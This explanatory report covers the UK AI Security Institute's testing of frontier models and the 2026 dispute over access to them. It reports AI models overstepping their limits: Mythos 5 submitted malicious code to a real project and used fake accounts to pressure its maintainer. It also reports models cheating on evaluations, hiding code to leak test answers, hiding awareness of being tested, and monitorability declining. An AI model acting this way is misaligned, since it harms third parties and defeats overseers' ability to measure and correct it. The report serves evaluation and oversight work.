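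This is probably the most useful kind of evidence the institute has on biological risk, because it measures what a model adds to what people could already do. But it covers only the written protocol. In other internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who consulted it more did better, though they may also have been more determined. The institute also found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put a whole one together.

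In its biology work of October 2026, the institute studied different questions, so the results do not replace these scores. In one study, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, it would be harder to control who can use those tools. In another, it removed dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. This worked as a safeguard, but further training might undo it.

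### Acting alone

The institute also measures how long a model can work without help. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed a software task that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. The cyber ranges are now a better guide to what models can do, since one of them, The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours.

RepliBench is a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tests were simplified versions of real tasks, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside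 the laboratory. It had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

In July 2026 the institute accidentally got some evidence about unprompted behaviour during the hacking test in which it had left internet access on. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the code would have reached everyone who used the software. The institute found no real-world harm.

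After the accident, the testers tried GPT-6 Astra in similar situations before OpenAI released it. Other language models simulated everything in these tests, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's software for blocking cyber misuse was off, so the result shows what the model attempts but not how often an attack would get through.

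### Safeguards

To test safeguards, the institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get a model to do what its makers have forbidden. By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

The effort required had gone up, however. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's biological safeguards, using a method that was already public. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new method. That much work would put off many amateurs, though it won't stop a determined state.

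This comparison shows safeguards at their best, because companies guard biology more carefully than most subjects. The same model could be much easier to break on other topics, and simple tricks that anyone could look up worked on some companies' models. Safeguards were better at companies that put effort into them, and did not improve automatically as models became more capable. In one public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

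In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can find jailbreaks, the hours an expert would need to find them by hand are a weaker barrier.

### Have companies changed anything because of the tests?

Developers say they have acted on the institute's findings. The best-documented case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credited the two bodies with findings that helped it improve its tools against misuse. OpenAI said that the institute had been attacking its biological safeguards since May, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had given the testers unreleased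 prototypes of its safeguards.

NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, pointed to "concrete security improvements" as a result, but it referred readers to the companies' own posts and was praising its own staff's work, so its statement is not independent confirmation. CyberScoop, a news site, also relied on those posts. All these reports of the changes therefore trace back to two companies, which had good reason to look responsible. The institute had a reason to agree with them, since AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping developers as one of the work's two purposes.

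The claims are still probably true. The institute found real vulnerabilities, and a company that has just learned of a hole in its defences will usually fix it. But nobody has published a measurement of how much safer the fixes made a model. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours doesn't measure this, because it compares two different models and the companies had added several layers of protection by then. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute may have contributed to this improvement, but its share is unknown, because OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to new training techniques and its testers include its own staff and various outsiders.

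These are also changes to safeguards, which companies want to improve anyway. A delayed or cancelled release would be much stronger evidence of influence. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute found that the model was more prone to unauthorised attacks than its predecessors. The release shows that an adverse result obliges a company to do little, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the finding, since the public version has protections that the testers had turned off.

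The effect on government advice is easier to trace. Zorz reported that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to review their risk assessments.

### What a failed attempt proves

A model that breaks into a network in a test is able to break into that network, but a model that fails may have done so for reasons other than a lack of ability.

First, chance limits what a small number of test runs can show. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker can also try more often than a tester. Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten in April, and at that rate someone who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

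A model may also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. The failure therefore gave almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later the newer checkpoint solved the range, so anyone reassured by the first result would have had to change their mind even though no new model had been announced.

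Results also depend heavily on the testers' effort. When the institute spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The better scaffold could also match the old one's performance with 13% of the tokens. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar effect in an American consultancy's test, a break-in on a live network. Only Claude Mythos completed the test until a cheap scaffold closed the gap between the models.

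The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its single-skill hacking tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows they would do better with more. It also often lacks the access needed to fine-tune a model (train it further on a particular task). A criminal gang or foreign state with an open-weight model would have neither limit, so the institute says it may be underestimating what models can do.

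Cheating produces errors in the other direction. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked for cheating had tried it in some of the institute's hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a computer that was not the target. One model faced a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. When testers asked models about their behaviour afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

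Staff therefore read the records by hand before publishing a result, and the institute knows of no successful cheating in its published figures. This checking takes time, and staff have little of it before a model is released. It also may not always be enough, since cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests of how a model chooses to behave, rather than what it can do, have a further problem called evaluation awareness. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper by the American policy institute IAPS, cites the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

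A simple calculation shows why this matters. Call the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test *s*. The rate of bad behaviour that testers see is then

*s* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it doesn't).

Testers mainly want to know how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, because ordinary users aren't testing it. Suppose they run 100 tests and see no bad behaviour. If the model never suspected a test, they can be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time. If it suspected a test in 80 of the runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 20 clean runs are too few to rule out misbehaviour one time in eight.

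This is the worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. If it also suspected a test during nearly all its ordinary work, its good behaviour would carry over to real use. The problem arises when a model can tell tests from real use, and there is some evidence that models can. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model.

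Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. According to IAPS, Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was aware of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at hiding this awareness. Monitoring may also become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

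Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they suppressed this awareness and less common when they strengthened it. There is less evidence for the newest models. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had affected a decision the model made in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

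In the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and continued. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model's reasons for believing this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and concluded that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A model that justifies harmful actions this way in a test might also do so in real use.

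Good behaviour is harder to interpret. More realistic tests could help, but they are difficult to create when the model being tested is good at investigating computers. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

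The institute and Anthropic both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests based on the July incident, but they disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or a better ability to spot the test could explain the improvement.

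## What happened when British testers lost early access in September 2026?

From the start of September to 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute could not count on seeing new American models before their release. It missed at least one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and may have missed several more. The US government then dropped its objection, and UK ministers announced that early testing would continue. The companies and the US government have explained little of this publicly, so parts of this account rely on unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

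### Early access before September

From the start, the institute had trouble getting early access to models. Politico reported that by April 2024, most of the developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing were still not allowing it. They had not agreed on dates, though, so none had technically missed a deadline.

By autumn 2025 the institute's access was much better. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute tested models before and after release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

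Outsiders could not check how complete this coverage was. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models the institute tests, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

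In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside America to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June Anthropic began offering its strongest model in two versions. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block some risky work. Mythos, for approved organisations, is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted.

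On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it was so hard to comply selectively. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister was describing past access, and the order had just shown that Washington could end such access overnight.

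Washington later lifted the restrictions, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The same month, a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove British access to important technologies, according to *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The institute's problem had therefore changed since 2024, because companies were now mostly willing to share their models early but increasingly needed their own government's approval.

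### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times later reported that the company had given the model to American testing organisations but not to the institute. Several articles picked up the story on 9 September. One of them, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), says this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

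Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, acknowledged in a letter that the institute did not have the model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

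The reason is much less clear. In its announcement, Anthropic said who could use Mythos 5.1 but did not explain why a government tester had to be treated like any other foreign user. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted the previous version, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations, but the institute had still been able to test it.

Pressure from Washington is the most likely explanation. Jones (2026) notes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic was already working with the US government on access to the model, and had partnered with it to develop one of the company's two access schemes, the one for life scientists.

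The institute's accident in July may also have contributed. After Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during the institute's hacking test, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. The company may understandably have been wary of handing over the next version a few weeks later. But neither side has given this as the reason, and OpenAI let the institute test its new GPT-6 Astra that same week, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorised actions in the institute's hacking tests.

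A general dislike of outside scrutiny is a weaker explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another outside group, which had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI.

In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". But people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Semafor described British fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models.

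### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. According to its sources, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

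Neither official gave a name. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not comment and that the White House did not answer reporters' questions. The request is well sourced because officials from both governments described it, but nobody has published its text or said when the White House made it. The date matters because Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the report. Politico inferred from Anthropic's handling of that model that the company had complied, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

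A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the developers are American companies and this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that was the policy, either the White House had not applied it strictly or American reviewers had worked quickly, because the institute tested GPT-6 Astra around the time of its launch on 3 September. Outsiders also can't compare the request with written policy, because the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

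The second reason was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is good at hacking can find flaws in American networks, and the government might want to fix them before anyone else has the model. This makes some sense for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1, but less for one that is about to go on sale, because many people far less friendly than the institute will soon be able to use it too.

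Officially, the White House had asked the companies to delay British access, not refuse it. But a delay can do as much damage as a refusal. If American officials finish their review the day before a launch, British testers have no time to find problems and the company has no time to fix them.

### Which models did the institute miss?

Mythos 5.1 is the only model certain to have been affected. On 22 September, two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the White House request as covering these three models, but neither company answered his questions.

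| Model | Launched in 2026 | Tested by the institute before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | De Zoete acknowledged it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Unclear | Same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | The institute published results |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports, unconfirmed by Anthropic |
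| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI |

Losing access to Mythos 5.1 mattered for people in Britain even though the model was restricted to approved American laboratories and security teams. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had put the same underlying model on general sale as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block some high-risk work. Those safeguards were meant to keep ordinary users from using abilities that the institute had apparently had no chance to measure.

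It is also unclear whether the institute later tested the affected models. On 10 September neither Anthropic nor the government would say whether British researchers would eventually receive Mythos 5.1. The government refuses to comment on individual models, so it is difficult to find out whether the others were tested.

### What the institute could do about it

The institute could ask for the models but could not require the companies to provide them, and the companies broke no contract by withholding them. It could still test the models after release if it had a way to use them.

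Testing after release still has some value. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can use it like any other customer and try to get past its safeguards. If the institute succeeds, it can tell the company, which can change the filters on a model running on its own servers without waiting for the next version. The institute can also warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre about new hacking abilities, so organisations can strengthen their defences.

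However, developers often switch off safeguards for the institute's hacking tests, but ordinary customers get the version with them on. Testing Fable 5.1 as a customer would therefore reveal more about Anthropic's filters than about the model itself. The institute could not become a customer for Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic restricted it to American organisations.

Late testing also means the public can use a model before anyone has fixed the flaws the institute would have found. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". If that is true, each model the institute does not test in time may be released without some of those changes.

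According to Ticong, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high, and the company warned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. The institute had discovered the original problem by accident in July, so it was well placed to check whether Anthropic had fixed it, but it could not do so before the launch without access to the model.

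MPs struggled to get answers too. The BIST Committee had asked to meet the institute in July, but the institute did not respond until September, and then offered a date when members were away. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work". Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention access to models, and Politico reported the White House request the next day.

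### Access returns

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this, and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

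Only the British side has commented on the record about the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times. The governments have not published any agreement. As reported, the change allows American developers to share models with the institute without upsetting the White House, but does not commit them to doing so.

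Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October about how they work with the institute, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The institute appeared at the same hearing. By then the companies had no current refusal to defend when discussing their cooperation.

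Ministers say that early testing has continued since then. On 3 December Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", in an answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). There is little reason to doubt this for at least some models, but Elmore did not name any, so his answer doesn't show whether the institute has seen every major release since October. The MP had asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and Elmore did not say whether the institute had tested it. The institute has also published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but the publication date does not show when testing began.

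### Did diplomacy work?

Supporters of the voluntary system can fairly point out that Britain recovered its access 18 days after the White House request became public, sooner than Parliament could have passed a law. The companies had shared models willingly before the request and, by the government's account, did so again afterwards, which suggests that they value the institute's work. A British law would not have removed the pressure from Washington either, and it might have left Anthropic and OpenAI facing a British demand for a model and an American request to withhold it.

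Eighteen days is quick for diplomacy, but it was too slow to let the institute test four models before launch. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were already on the market when the request became public, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than three weeks. Diplomacy could still restore access to future models.

It is also unclear how much British diplomacy achieved. Narayan and his colleagues had good reason to claim credit, but the US government's attitude to AI safety was already changing. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters saw the reversal on British testing as part of a softer line on international safety work. If a shift in American politics caused the reversal, another shift could undo it, however well Britain lobbied.

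The evidence therefore suggests that voluntary access is unreliable. A request was enough to interrupt it, even though the companies were apparently free to decline. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". The committee's remedy was statutory powers over access, but these would overcome a company's reluctance more easily than the American government's. In June Washington had used a binding export control order against Anthropic, which a British law could not have overridden.

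## What access would an independent evaluator need?

An evaluator who receives a model before its release may still be unable to answer the most important questions about it. The AI Security Institute usually gets a saved version of the model through an API, sometimes with the safeguards off. With that access, it can find out whether the model can break into a network, but not whether the model misbehaved while the company's staff were using it, or whether anyone at the company would have noticed.

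### Kinds of access, from shallow to deep

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending a model inputs and reading its outputs is a poor way to find rare failures. This black-box access also seldom shows why a failure happened, so the evaluator can't tell where else it might occur. They wanted auditors to examine the model's internals, training data, code and documentation, as well as the developer's own test results.

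At the shallowest level of access, evaluators use the same product as any customer. They can test what the public can get from the model and how easily its safeguards break. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, they don't know whether it was able to comply.

Evaluators need both the final version of a model and one without safeguards. By comparing the two, they can estimate how much of the danger the safeguards remove, and how much would return if someone found a jailbreak. OpenAI gave the testing group METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, as METR (2026) reported in June.

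The model's written reasoning helps to explain its behaviour, but companies often show customers only a summary. METR got the raw text for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might have counted both as successes. The reasoning can show whether a model knew it was breaking the rules, though it may omit the real motive.

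Further training can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. If a model does badly on questions about viruses, but a little extra training on similar questions raises its score sharply, it probably had the knowledge already, and a thief with a copy of the model could bring it out too. The institute often lacks the access needed to test for this, though a company can provide it without handing over the model, by running the training on its own computers.

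Access to a model's parameters, and to the activity they produce as it runs, is most useful when evaluators don't trust what the model writes. They can look for signs that the model recognises a test without saying so, or suppress that recognition and see whether its behaviour gets worse. These methods are still new. Anyone who copies the parameters has the model, so they are also among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

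Evaluators need access to a company's documents and staff to assess the company as well as its model. With that access, they can find out who has the authority to stop a launch, what the company's own tests found and whether its monitoring works. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises of this kind from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses. METR found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the exercise there began, a gap that nobody could have discovered by questioning a model.

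The deepest access covers models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also try to sabotage its successor long before either is released. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise covered one month.

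The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. To judge whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus, the institute mostly needs the model without safeguards, permission to train it further and enough time. It needs access to a company's internal models, records and staff to judge whether the company might lose control of its AI agents, because that danger begins before there is a product to test.

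Recent work on auditing has likewise shifted its focus from the model to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover how the company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how far the auditors had to take the company's word. At the first level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the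 top two levels are not yet feasible, so even an evaluator with the best access available today has to trust the company to some extent.

### How long do evaluators get?

An evaluator may learn less from two days of deep access than from two months of shallow access. METR publishes some details of its testing time, but comparable figures for the AI Security Institute are hard to find.

METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, the model that the institute missed, before Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported that it had also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and had used five tasks to evaluate it. It called that evaluation preliminary,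 and did not try to assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds.

Ten business days is very little time for this work. The institute once spent two weeks just improving the scaffold for one model, so an evaluator with two weeks in total would have to skip that step or do little else.

Evaluators need notice as well as testing time, so that they can build harder tests before they receive the model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on a small amount of evidence that Anthropic had shared.

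A drawback of early testing is that the model may change afterwards. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. By November METR had learned much more about Anthropic's research from a separate study, and it advised readers to consult that study instead. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as lapsed when those assumptions no longer hold. An evaluator would therefore need to see a model early enough for the company to fix problems, and again in its final form.

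### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. At Anthropic they have access similar to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outsiders would instead study the material and publish their conclusions.

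According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. The comparison overstates the team's independence because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners.

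OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged similar access on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Each of the four organisations has a specific task.

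| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Its own risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions and delay; restrictions on using what staff say |
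| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A report on released models | As above, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Findings as the work goes on | As above; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

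Two embedded evaluation pilots with OpenAI are longer than a typical pre-release test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but its agreement prevents it from publishing any results about that model. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn least about internal-only models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine.

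Apollo Research can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep a worried employee's true account out of the report. Apollo Research can still say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

OpenAI's right to request a delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it. But if the delay lasts until after the model launches, customers and governments will learn of the problem too late to avoid it.

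Even so, these terms are better than the summer's. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries METR wrote for the company's documents on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text. Under the new agreements, Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

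The arrangement still falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the arrangement did not meet the commitment.

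Independence is also a difficulty, because in each case the company chose its evaluators. OpenAI must also approve individual Transluce staff, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. METR took none from Anthropic for its recent study of the company's research, and it can afford to refuse because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

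All the embedded teams come from private organisations, so the British government does not automatically learn what they find. Parliament also does not see evidence that the evaluators withhold from the public.

### The dispute over METR's redacted report

Parliament faced this problem in November 2026. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

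METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

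An earlier document shows how much such material can matter. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement left out much of this uncertainty, though it was not false.

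In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

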